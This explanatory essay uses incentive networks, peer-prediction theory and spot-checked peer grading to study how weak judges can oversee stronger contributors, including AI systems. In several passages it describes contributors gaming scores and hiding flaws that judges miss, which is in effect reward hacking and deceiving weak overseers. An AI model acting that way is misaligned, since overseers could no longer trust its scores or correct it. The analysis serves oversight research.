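# Weak validators grading stronger contributors: what incentive networks show about overseeing AI

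## Paying for work that the judges could not have done

An incentive network pays many people or machines for work and relies largely on other participants to judge its quality. Review sites, online markets for small tasks and some blockchain projects are examples. The judges often could not have done the work themselves, but their judgments can still be useful. Diners who could not have cooked a meal can rate it for a restaurant guide because they can taste it. Problems arise when judges can neither do the work nor easily tell whether it is good. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem as their systems surpass the people who supervise them, so the records of incentive networks offer some evidence about when such supervision works and when it fails.

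A contributor produces a piece of work, a judge scores it, and a rule turns scores into rewards, usually money or tokens that trade for money. The capability gap is how much better the contributor is at the task than the judge. Ground truth is the correct answer, or the true quality of the work, known independently of anything the judges report. When ground truth is easy to obtain, the payer can compare the work with it directly and hardly needs judges. The problem is harder when ground truth is hard to obtain, late or missing.

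### Three cases

Decentralized validator networks replace the employer with a protocol. The best-known example is Bittensor, a blockchain network that consists of separate competitions, or subnets, each for one kind of AI-related work. As Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets* explains, contributors called miners do the work and judges called validators score it. A validator's voting power depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked in the network, and so does its share of the rewards. The sums are not trivial. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, put total payments at about $1.2 million a day across 128 subnets, with 41% going to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnets' owners. (Maymin discloses part-ownership of a project on the network.)

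One subnet, NOVA, pays for drug candidates. In its newest competition, according to the trade outlet TAO Daily's *NOVA (SN68) Spotlight*, miners submit amino acid sequences for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Filters discard implausible sequences, a predictive model scores the rest on ten metrics, and a laboratory is to test up to 50 of the designs. The laboratory results are the ground truth, but they come only after the scoring. Four weeks in, every winning design used the same germline, the genetic template on which an antibody is built. That template may be the best one for the target, or the scoring model may be biased towards it, and no one can tell which from the scores alone.

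Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying judges that many networks could adopt. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for settings such as product reviews and academic refereeing, where no objective outcome will arrive in time to settle who was right. Suppose a journal has two referees rate the same manuscript. They need not be able to write it themselves. The journal uses the first referee's rating to predict the second's, then pays the first referee according to how well that prediction fits the rating the second actually gives.

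Crowdsourced labelling has been in everyday use the longest of the three. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters pay workers to complete small tasks. For *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) posted a typical task, which paid 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words and list every spelling mistake with its line number and correction. The researchers had planted 20 mistakes in each article, so they knew the correct answers, which an ordinary requester would not. A crowd worker who labels photographs is a contributor whose labels somebody else has to assess, while one who picks the better of two chatbot answers is a judge, quite possibly of an answer they could not have written.

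### Two payment problems

How to pay contributors once they have been scored is a separate question from how to pay judges so that they score honestly, though the two are easy to confuse.

A network can pay contributors in proportion to their scores or give the whole reward to the winner. Bittensor's Subnet 1 does the latter. *Subnet 1 Incentive Mechanism*, a page by the subnet's operator, Macrocosmos, describes a competition in which the best solution takes the full reward until a better one displaces it, and the reward shrinks the longer the leader goes unchallenged. Such rules sharpen competition, but they don't make the scores more accurate. If the score is a poor measure of quality, a stronger incentive only makes contributors chase it harder. Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* tells subnet creators to plan for miners' "relentless tendency to optimize their scores" and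 to expect frequent updates as new exploits appear.

Paying judges poses a different problem, because nobody above them has the right answers. Miller and colleagues point out that forming an opinion takes time while the benefit goes to other people, and that raters may distort their reports out of kindness, fear of retaliation or a conflict of interest. Sometimes later events show whether a judge was right, so a payer can compare old stock recommendations with later prices, or forecasts with the weather. Otherwise, a site could recruit people to rate the raters, as the news site Slashdot did, but those people would need to be motivated too. The remaining option is to compare judges with one another.

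Bittensor takes that option, lowering a validator's pay when its scores depart from the consensus of the other validators. But paying for agreement can reward dishonest reports. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a system that pays for matching the next customer's report gives this buyer an incentive to hide the complaint. Peer prediction is meant to remove that incentive.

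Theorists assess such schemes by asking whether honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being dishonest while the others stay honest. Passing this test doesn't show that the judges will be honest, because a scheme can have other equilibria. Suppose a network pays two judges whenever their marks match, and both mark everything "good" without looking. Neither can gain by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the marks contain no information about the work.

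### Four ways a judge can be weak

"Weak judge" covers several conditions that call for different remedies. A judge may lack ability, effort, information or an honest interest in the result.

A judge lacks ability if they cannot tell good work from bad even when they try hard and can see the material. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 paid participants two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, the participants got 55% right, barely better than chance. They then questioned a language model whose direct answers were right 75% of the time, and their accuracy rose to 71%. They would have done better to accept the model's direct answer every time. The conversation moved them towards the model's view, though less when the model was wrong, but they could not spot its errors well enough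 to improve on its accuracy.

In the proofreading task, workers missed some mistakes through lack of effort. Ho and colleagues offered some workers an extra dollar for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and those workers caught on average 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. Among workers with no bonus, those who knew that finding a single mistake would secure their base fee found 1.5 fewer than those who had no such guarantee and may have feared rejection. The researchers assigned the payment terms at random, so the groups should not have differed in how well they could spell, only in their incentive to read carefully.

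A willing and skilled judge can still fail without the relevant facts. For example, how often a machine breaks down is an objective measure of its quality, but other people learn it only if the owners tell them. In experiments on consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer before a less capable or less informed judge, and the adviser can control what the judge sees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of human consultancies, by Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Training the judge would do little to prevent such errors, but access to the evidence might help a great deal.

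Finally, a capable and well-informed judge may profit from a false score. The obvious danger in validator networks is collusion, in which participants coordinate their reports to raise their own rewards at the expense of accuracy. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined records from March 2023 to February 2025 and found that in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. A small group of holders could therefore have dictated the scores, though this concentration is not evidence that any group did.

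### Why effort is a poor guide to ability

Lazy judges and incapable ones are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce inaccurate scores. Paying for accuracy can partly distinguish them. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied what participants earned for good performance. Payment improved average results mainly where people responded by trying harder and the extra effort helped. Often it changed nothing, because people were already motivated or the task was too hard for more effort to matter.

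In one of the studies they describe, Libby and Lipe showed participants 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit, then paid some of them for each one they remembered. The paid participants worked about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for unpaid participants, but when the task was to recognise the items on a new list, they scored 16.3 against 15.8. The extra effort improved recall considerably but recognition hardly at all. Extra effort can even do harm. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants a simple formula that predicted with 70% accuracy which students had won honours. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right, while those who earned ten cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right.

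If bonuses fix careless grading in a network, its judges were therefore able to do the job all along, and the fix tells us very little about judges who cannot do it. A bonus that fails does not establish that judges lack the ability either, because it may have been too small or tied to the wrong thing. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. But the bonus depended on whether the language model they had questioned became more accurate when it imitated a participant's style of questioning. It did not directly reward correct answers, so the result is only a weak test of whether those judges could have been more accurate.

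### Checking and producing

A judge can be less capable than a contributor and still be useful, because checking work can be much easier than producing it. Completing a hard sudoku may take a long search, while checking a completed grid only requires looking along each row, column and box. A proof in a formal language is an even better example, because finding it may take rare mathematical talent, yet a program can verify each step. The judge mainly has to make sure that the theorem as written is the one people care about. Some paid competitions also have work that is easier to check than to produce. In the first contest on Subnet 1, miners wrote programs to compress data. Macrocosmos ran each program and measured its speed and how much it shrank the data, which doesn't require knowing how to write a compressor.

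Other tasks give the judge no such help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts sudoku with factual recall, where confirming an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Checking can even be harder than doing the work. Writing a working program can be fairly easy, but *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out that showing it has no security flaws may take an exhaustive audit. Having more acceptable answers makes the contributor's task easier, since any one of them will do, but it doesn't necessarily help a judge who has to rule on whatever is submitted. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but it may still be difficult to say exactly where its edge runs.

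Essays and research plans do not fit this scheme well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues, informally, that creative work is if anything easier to evaluate than to produce, since the writer has to search for something both good and new. That may well be right, but as the same paper notes, the check in such domains is an approximate judgment of quality, so selecting by it raises the expected quality of the output without guaranteeing that any particular piece is sound. Research plans are even harder to judge, because much of the evidence that would show a plan to be good depends on results that do not exist yet.

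How much easier it is to check work than to produce it is partly an empirical question. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models solve open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then check their own solutions step by step, with human annotations as the ground truth. All three were right about a larger share of steps when checking than when solving. The paper suggests that a checker may therefore not have to be as powerful as the system it checks. The inference is reasonable, but each model checked its own work, so the judge was exactly as capable as the contributor. The result bears on whether checking is easier than producing, but not on whether it is easier by enough to make up for a weaker judge.

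### Scalable oversight and the value of a payment record

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger AI systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two definitions of the underlying problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focus mainly on judges' scarce effort, asking how to train AI models with a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focus mainly on judges' missing ability, asking how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues think scarce effort is likely to become a problem first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers well before the code exceeds what an expert could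 understand. Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses a scalable oversight protocol in production.

Researchers have had no production record to study, so they have relied mostly on experiments, which are usually short. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and the model they questioned had no incentive to mislead them. A paid network runs for months or years, and its contributors earn more if they find ways to raise their scores without improving their work. Training an AI system on judges' scores creates a comparable pressure, since it reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the judges meant to reward it. The comparison is imperfect because a miner chooses a strategy for money and can leave, while training changes the contributor itself. A network's ledger also shows only who earned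 what, and often how each judge voted. It cannot show whether the work deserved the money unless somebody obtained the ground truth separately.

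## What peer prediction guarantees in theory

The theory of peer prediction identifies which reports would earn the most for an ideal judge, one who understands the rules, reasons correctly about probabilities and cares only about the payment. It cannot show how real people behave, but it can show that a scheme is unsound if it would pay an ideal judge to lie.

Suppose throughout this section that Ana and Ben each examine the same piece of work and report whether it is good or bad. Half of all work is good. Each judge forms the right opinion 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so Ben is no more likely to be wrong about a piece when Ana is wrong about it. Whoever pays them never learns whether the work is good.

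### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme is output agreement, which pays each judge a dollar whenever their reports match. If both are honest, they are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so they match with probability 0.68. Honesty is an equilibrium because when Ana thinks a piece is good, she expects an honest Ben to say "good" with probability 0.68, so she does best to say what she thinks. But the lazy equilibrium, in which both always say "good", pays each judge a dollar every time instead of 68 cents on average, and takes no work.

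If 90% of the work is good, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. When Ana thinks a piece is bad, there is still a 62% chance that Ben will call it good, so she earns more by calling it good too.

Output agreement also discourages judges from revealing what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such schemes, gives the example of a game in which two players earn points for labelling a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell the species. Because the scheme rewards guessing what most people would say, the players who know most lose most by answering honestly, and the scheme can at best collect common knowledge.

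### Scoring a prediction

Miller and colleagues replace the test for a match with a scoring rule, a formula for grading forecasts. A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected score only if they state the probabilities they believe. One example is the Brier rule. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) uses a form in which the score is twice the probability the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% but announces 90% should expect to score 0.08 points less than by announcing 70%.

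As with the journal's two referees, the payer uses Ana's report to forecast Ben's, then grades that forecast with the scoring rule. The forecast requires a prior, the probabilities that hold before anyone has looked at the piece, which here are the share of work that is good and the judges' error rate.

When 90% of the work is good, the payer forecasts a 78% chance that Ben will say "good" if Ana says "good", and a 62% chance if she says "bad". If Ana thinks the piece is bad, she also believes the chance is 62%. Saying "bad" makes the payer's forecast match her belief, which gives her an expected score of 0.53. Saying "good" would produce a forecast she considers too high and lower her expected score to 0.47. She therefore expects a higher score from answering honestly, even though Ben will probably disagree with her.

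The proof for the general case works the same way. If Ben is honest, Ana's honest report produces the forecast she would make herself, and a strictly proper rule gives that forecast the highest expected score. The argument requires that different opinions imply different forecasts, and Miller and colleagues show that this can fail only by coincidence. The payer does the calculation for Ana, so she has to trust it.

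The payer can also encourage effort by paying more per point. In the earlier case, where half of the work is good, suppose Ben is careful and honest. Ana's expected score is then 0.56 if she examines the piece and 0.44 if she says "good" without looking. If examining a piece costs her the equivalent of a dollar, the payer has to offer nearly eight dollars a point for the difference of 0.13 to cover that cost. Miller and colleagues note that larger payments can overcome a conflict of interest in the same way, provided that the payer knows roughly how much the false report is worth to the judge.

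None of this removes the lazy equilibrium. If Ana and Ben both always say "good", each scores 0.80, compared with 0.56 for honest work. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that covers the simplest setting, with two judges, two possible reports and a single task. In that setting, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium and collects only the reports also has an uninformative equilibrium in which the judges score higher.

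Kong and colleagues showed how to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium for larger groups of judges when there are two possible reports, by choosing the scoring rule and adjusting the payments. The payer must still know the prior, and one report must be more common than the other. When exactly half of the work is good, judges who all swap "good" and "bad" produce the same pattern of reports as honest judges, so any payment based on that pattern pays both groups the same.

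### Asking a second question

The payer often has no reliable prior. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to manage without one: the payer can ask the judges for the missing information or have them rate many similar pieces of work.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, takes the first route. Each judge answers two questions: what do you think, and what share of the other judges will give each answer? The second answer earns a score for accuracy. The first earns a score for being more common than the judges collectively predicted, calculated as the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. (The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.)

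Suppose that a large crowd of judges like Ana and Ben rate a good piece. About 80% of them say "good". Those who say "good" predict that 68% of the crowd will agree, while those who say "bad" predict that only 32% will say "good", and the average prediction is 58%. Because "good" is more common than predicted, that answer scores 0.31, while "bad" is less common than predicted and scores -0.62. For a bad piece, the two scores are swapped. Ana is 80% sure the piece is good, so she can expect to score 0.13 for saying so and -0.43 for lying.

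Ana expects the crowd as a whole to underestimate how many people agree with her, because her own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. Judges who came to the opposite view lack this evidence. If everybody says "good" and predicts that everybody will, the actual share equals the predicted one and the answer scores 0.

The payer no longer needs to know the prior, although the judges must still share one. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that the scheme's guarantee holds only as the number of judges per task grows without limit, which is unaffordable when each judgment costs money. Other researchers devised a version for small groups, but it gives the maximum reward to judges who blindly give the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add the practical objection that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about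 probabilities.

### Using many tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh take the second approach. Their scheme pays judges only for how much more often they agree about the same piece of work than about different pieces. Honest judges agree more often about the same piece, but judges who always say "good" agree just as often about different pieces, so they earn nothing.

Ana and Ben both rate one piece, and each also rates a piece that the other doesn't see. The payer gives each of them a dollar if their reports on the shared piece match, then takes a dollar from each if Ana's report on her separate piece matches Ben's on his. Neither judge may know which piece is shared. Honest judges match on the shared piece with probability 0.68 and on the separate pieces with probability 0.50, so each earns $0.68 - $0.50 = $0.18 on average. Judges who always say "good" match both times and earn $1 - $1 = $0. Judges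 who toss a coin also earn nothing on average, even if the coin is weighted to come up "good" as often as the work is good.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium if every judge who tries is right more than half the time. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more if judges have no reason to treat one task differently from another. Judges who swap their labels earn the same 0.18, so they gain nothing from the coordination this requires. The payer doesn't need to know the prior, though the size of the payment still depends on it. If 90% of the work is good, honest judges often agree even when they grade different pieces, so their pay falls to 0.06.

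The result holds for two possible reports, but with more, the subtraction may no longer be enough. Suppose judges grade essays from one to five. An essay that gets a one from Ana is more likely than most to get a one or a two from Ben. If they agree to write "one" whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two, their reports will match even when one of them would have given a one and the other a two, and they will earn more than honest graders would. Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 peer assessments by students in large online courses. The condition that rules out this trick held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

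Shnayder and colleagues' solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two different grades as a match if, when one judge gives the first, the other is more likely than usual to give the second. A one and a two then already match, so graders gain nothing by reporting them as the same grade. No strategy pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the work pays strictly less. But some grades become interchangeable. If "ape" and "monkey" match the same set of labels, a judge who sees an ape can report a monkey without being paid less. They also prove that for some patterns of opinion, no payment rule of this kind can make honesty strictly better than every such alternative.

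*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the payer has to know, for each pair of grades, whether the two grades tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues show how to estimate this from the reports themselves when there are enough tasks.

### What happens when the judges are weak

The expected payment of 0.18 depends on both judges being fairly accurate. When half of the work is good, the expected payment is (2a - 1)(2b - 1)/2, where a and b are the probabilities that Ana and Ben are right. The table applies the multi-task rule to different kinds of honest judges.

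| Honest judges | Match on the same piece | Match on different pieces | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right 80% of the time, independently | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both right 55% of the time, independently | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Both right 20% of the time, independently | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One right 80% of the time, the other 20% | 0.32 | 0.50 | -0.18 |
| Both right 80% of the time, always wrong together | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

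In a study by Recchia and colleagues, unaided participants were right 55% of the time. Two such judges would earn half a cent where Ana and Ben earn 18 cents, so the payer would have to multiply the payments by 36 to offer the same reward for effort. Judges with no ability would earn nothing however hard they tried.

Judges who are usually wrong are a worse problem. If a contributor has learned to make bad work look good, and good work is less showy, two judges might be right only 20% of the time. They would still earn 18 cents on average, because their reports agree as often as those of competent judges. A judge who saw through the deception and reported honestly would lose 18 cents on average when paired with one who did not. Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude such cases by assuming that judges beat chance. They suggest testing judges in advance on tasks with known answers, but a capability gap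 makes such tasks hard to find.

### Finding an informed minority

Combining judges' reports is a separate problem from paying the judges. When most judges are wrong, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, even if every judge is honest. Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a remedy in *Nature* that uses the truth serum's second question. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

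Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that choosing Philadelphia is a common mistake, so they too expect "Philadelphia" to be popular. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, even if it loses. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* calls this awareness of what other people know "meta-knowledge".

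We can apply the rule to Ana and Ben's task by changing the judges' accuracy so that a majority can be wrong. Suppose that good work convinces 90% of judges, while bad work contains a hidden flaw and still convinces 60%. Half of the work is good, as before. A large panel rates a flawed piece, and 60% of its members call it good. Those members predict that 78% of the panel will say "good". The 40% who noticed the flaw predict 66%, since they know how easy it is to miss. The average prediction is about 73%. "Bad" gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 27%, so it is more popular than expected and the rule correctly picks it. If the piece had been good, 90% would have said so against an average prediction of 77%, and the rule would have picked "good".

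The rule works here because every judge is unsure whether the piece is good, and so predicts that between 60% and 90% of judges will say "good". The actual share is 90% if the piece is good and 60% if it is flawed. The rule requires that judges be more likely to say "good" when the work is good than when it is flawed, and that their predictions reflect how often each kind of work convinces people.

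A contributor who outperforms the judges can break the second condition. Suppose it finds a new kind of flaw that only 5% of judges notice, while everyone still expects 60% to vote "good" on flawed work. Then 95% vote "good", above the average prediction of 77%, so the rule endorses the flawed piece with more apparent confidence than it would a sound one. No one, including the judges who notice the flaw, knows how few of them there are. If no judge can see the flaw, the rule has no informed minority to identify.

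### What the guarantees assume

The schemes differ in what they require and in how well they protect against lazy agreement.

| Scheme | Main requirements | Result if everyone always says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Judges expect their peers to share their opinion | Pays more than honesty |
| Peer prediction (2005) | The payer and the judges share a prior | Can pay more than honesty |
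| Bayesian truth serum | The judges share a prior; the crowd is very large | Answers score 0 |
| Multi-task schemes | Many similar tasks; judges beat chance; with three or more grades, the payer knows or can estimate which occur together | Pays 0 |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Judges answer honestly and know how often good and flawed work convinces others | No payment; a unanimous vote reveals nothing |

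The standard proofs also assume that judges' errors are independent, that each judge has only one source of opinion about a piece of work, and that judges do not coordinate.

The assumption most strained by a capability gap is that judges' errors are independent. Weak judges are likely to miss the same subtle flaw, and a contributor who profits from high scores has a strong incentive to look for flaws that they all miss. Because the payer rewards agreement, judges who always err together earn 0.50 in the last row of the earlier table, almost three times as much as equally accurate judges whose errors are independent.

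The shared prior is almost as fragile. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings, with each type of product defined by the share of raters who liked it. That suits restaurants, where quality mostly means pleasing diners. But under the same definition, a flawed proof that convinces nine mathematicians in ten counts as a high-type product, and past ratings alone can't distinguish it from a correct proof that convinces as many. The judges may also know more than the prior allows for. Miller and colleagues discuss an economist on a mixed panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think and may shade her report towards their view. A strong judge among weak ones is in the same position if she knows what the others tend to miss.

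The assumption that judges' opinions have a single source was always doubtful. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that someone grading an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance, which gives judges something to agree on besides quality. Judges are more tempted to rely on these signals when quality is harder to judge.

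Coordination among judges depends mainly on whether they have an interest in being honest, and a payer can discourage it however weak the judges are. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing each judge's peer at random after the reports are in, so that judges who want to collude don't know whose report to match. They also suggest looking for suspicious patterns in the ratings and sending doubtful cases to an outside expert, who must be able to tell whether the work is good.

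## Why judges can settle on cheap signals, and what spot checks add

Under the multi-task rule, judges who call everything "good" earn nothing, but judges who grade every piece by its length can earn a lot. Length is a cheap signal, meaning a feature that judges can see without effort and agree on, whatever the quality of the work. Gao and colleagues showed in 2016 that when such signals exist, peer prediction cannot guarantee that honest reporting earns the most. They proposed comparing a share of the reports with a trusted evaluation instead.

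### Agreeing on length

In Gao and colleagues' model, a judge can make an effort to form an informed opinion of a work's quality, or can effortlessly observe a feature that is unrelated to quality and looks the same to every judge. A restaurant reviewer, for example, can describe the decor without eating. The researchers assumed the feature was completely uninformative and effortless to observe for simplicity, but they say their results also hold when it partly tracks quality or takes a little effort to observe.

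Ana and Ben are again each right 80% of the time, and half of the work they judge is good. Suppose half of the pieces are long and length has nothing to do with quality. Under the multi-task rule, honest judges earn 18 cents on average. If Ana and Ben instead call every long piece "good" and every short one "bad" without reading any of them, they always match on the shared piece and match half the time on different pieces. Each then earns an average of $1 - $0.50 = $0.50, nearly three times as much as for honest judging.

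Neither judge can do better by switching alone. If Ben reports length while Ana reports quality, their reports match half the time whether they judge the same piece or different ones, so she earns nothing. A judge who reports length among honest colleagues also earns nothing. Reporting honestly and reporting length are therefore both equilibria, but judges earn more when they all report length.

Judges can gain from using an easy signal even if it divides the work unevenly. If only one piece in ten is long, judges who report length earn 18 cents, as much as honest ones, and save the effort of judging quality. They could also create an even split from any description of the work, for example by saying "good" whenever the title has an even number of letters. Judges who use an evenly spread signal earn still more when there are more grades. With five grades they earn 80 cents, which honest judges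 who sometimes disagree can never match.

Ana and Ben could judge the work but don't make the effort. Weaker judges have even more to gain from reporting length. Judges who are right only 55% of the time still earn 50 cents by reporting length, compared with half a cent for honest work.

### What the impossibility result covers

Gao and colleagues prove that the multi-task rule shares its weakness with every rule that calculates payments from the judges' reports alone, works for any group of three or more judges, and doesn't require the payer to know how the judges' opinions are distributed. For every such rule, there are settings in which honesty is not the best equilibrium for the judges. If honest work takes effort, there are settings in which every judge would be better off in some other equilibrium.

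Suppose that impressions of length follow the same statistical pattern as opinions of quality, with half favourable and any two judges agreeing 68% of the time. Reports based on length would then look exactly like honest ones. A payer who sees only the reports has to pay the same for both, and since observing length takes no effort, every judge does better by reporting it.

The theorem doesn't establish whether a cheap signal pays more in any particular case, and honesty can remain an equilibrium either way. But the payer can no longer be sure that honesty pays best, because that now depends on which other signals the judges have.

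The theorem doesn't apply to a payer who knows the prior, but knowing the prior isn't enough by itself to make honest work score best. In the original peer prediction scheme, Ana and Ben would score 0.56 for honest work and 0.80 for reporting length, because their length reports would always match. Kong and colleagues proved that honesty can be the best-paid equilibrium, but their proof doesn't cover a judge who can also see how long the piece is.

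Proofs of this kind can fail even without a cheap signal, because judges' opinions are more fine-grained than the reports they can give. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied judges who form an impression on a continuous scale and then must report "good" or "bad". Under several well-known schemes, most of the equilibria that exist with only two possible opinions disappear when opinions are continuous. Under output agreement, for example, if "good" is meant for only the best tenth of the work, a judge who thinks a piece just qualifies does better to say "bad", because most other judges probably will. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes paying judges for agreement between rankings.

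### Checking a random share of the work

Gao and colleagues propose using spot checks instead of comparing judges with each other. With some probability, a trusted evaluator also assesses the piece, and the judge earns a bonus for agreeing with the evaluator. If the piece isn't checked, the judge receives a fixed payment. Ana no longer has to guess what Ben will do, because his report doesn't affect her pay. If the checks are frequent enough, honest work is her best choice whatever the other judges do, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium.

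The required frequency follows from comparing her two options. Suppose the evaluator is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of Ana's. If she works honestly, they agree with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If she reports length, they agree with probability 0.50. Honest work therefore raises her chance of a bonus by 0.24 on each checked piece. The fixed payment for unchecked pieces makes no difference, since she receives it either way. The share of pieces to check is

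share = cost of effort / (bonus × gain in agreement).

If effort costs her 5 cents and the bonus is a dollar, the payer has to check about 21% of the pieces (0.05 / 0.24). These figures are illustrative, and the real cost of effort is usually unknown.

Gao and colleagues show that using peer prediction on the other 79%, instead of paying a fixed sum, raises the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. If the payer uses the multi-task rule on unchecked pieces, judges who all report length earn 50 cents each there, against 18 cents for honest judges. The spot checks then have to make up that 32-cent difference as well as the cost of effort. In this example, honest work pays less until the payer checks about 66% of the pieces, three times as many as with a fixed sum.

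The researchers verified that the same conclusion holds for every scheme they knew of that the impossibility theorem covers, assuming there is a signal that takes no effort and divides the work evenly. For schemes that also ask judges for predictions, they add a mild condition on the scoring rule. The comparison assumes that judges will find the equilibrium that pays them most. In the example, honesty is already an equilibrium under the multi-task rule without any checks, so a payer who is confident that judges will be honest if their colleagues are does not need the 66%.

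Arranging the judges in layers avoids this problem while still using peers, a method Gao and colleagues credit to de Alfaro and colleagues. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and each lower layer is paid for agreeing with the one above. Judges in the second layer gain nothing by agreeing among themselves on length, because their pay depends on matching first-layer judges, who have reason to be honest. If Ana is in the second layer and Ben is in the first, honest work raises her chance of matching him from 0.50 to 0.68, and the same calculation applies further down. Every judge has to know which layer they are in, and the trusted evaluators still have to be able to assess the work.

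### Spot checks in a university course

Two of the three researchers had already used spot checks in a course on computers and society at the University of British Columbia. *Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes three years of the course, each with about 70 students who wrote short essays nearly every week. Teaching assistants (TAs) could not have graded every essay, so students graded one another's.

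New graders began under supervision. A TA graded every essay they reviewed, and only the TA's grade counted. Students who reviewed well became independent, and their grades then counted. An independent student automatically received full marks for each review unless a TA checked it. TAs checked some essays at random and, in the latest version, every essay graded 80% or higher, so that students could not avoid work by giving everyone high marks. A TA who found a poor review could go back and grade that student's earlier reviews. Students could also appeal the grades on their own essays.

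The system depended on choosing and training graders as well as checking them. In 2011 the standard for independence was lenient, and TAs later had to return many unreliable graders to supervision. For 2013 the instructors wrote a more detailed grading guide and let students practise on old essays with agreed grades. Students' grading errors fell by about 4% with each practice essay. By the end of term every student was independent, and only one had ever lost that status.

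Independent students wrote better reviews than supervised ones, but the system had promoted them because they reviewed well, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the checks. Wright and colleagues also didn't run a comparison class without checks. Their results show that the scheme was workable, and that students graded poorly partly because they lacked skill, which practice could improve.

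*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a successor used in four later course offerings, each with 118 to 194 students. In each offering, three to five TAs checked 474 to 934 essays. Each offering had 11 assignments, so the TAs checked over a fifth of the essays even if the fewest checks fell in the largest class.

The TAs concentrated on essays with suspiciously high grades, essays the graders disagreed on, and work by supervised students. Targeting disagreement is a sensible way to find careless or erratic graders. It would miss a group who all relied on the same easy-to-check signal, because they would agree, but random checks can still catch them.

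### When the evaluator is weak too

A TA can tell whether a 300-word essay is any good. As the work gets harder to judge, the evaluator's accuracy and the reward for honest work both fall. In the table, Ana's accuracy stays at 80% and the cost of her effort stays at 5 cents.

| Evaluator's accuracy | Agreement if Ana is honest | Gain from honest work | Share to check with a $1 bonus | Bonus needed if a fifth are checked |
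|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 21% | $1.04 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 33% | $1.67 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 83% | $4.17 |
| 55% | 0.53 | 0.03 | Checking everything is not enough | $8.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Checking everything is not enough | No bonus is enough |

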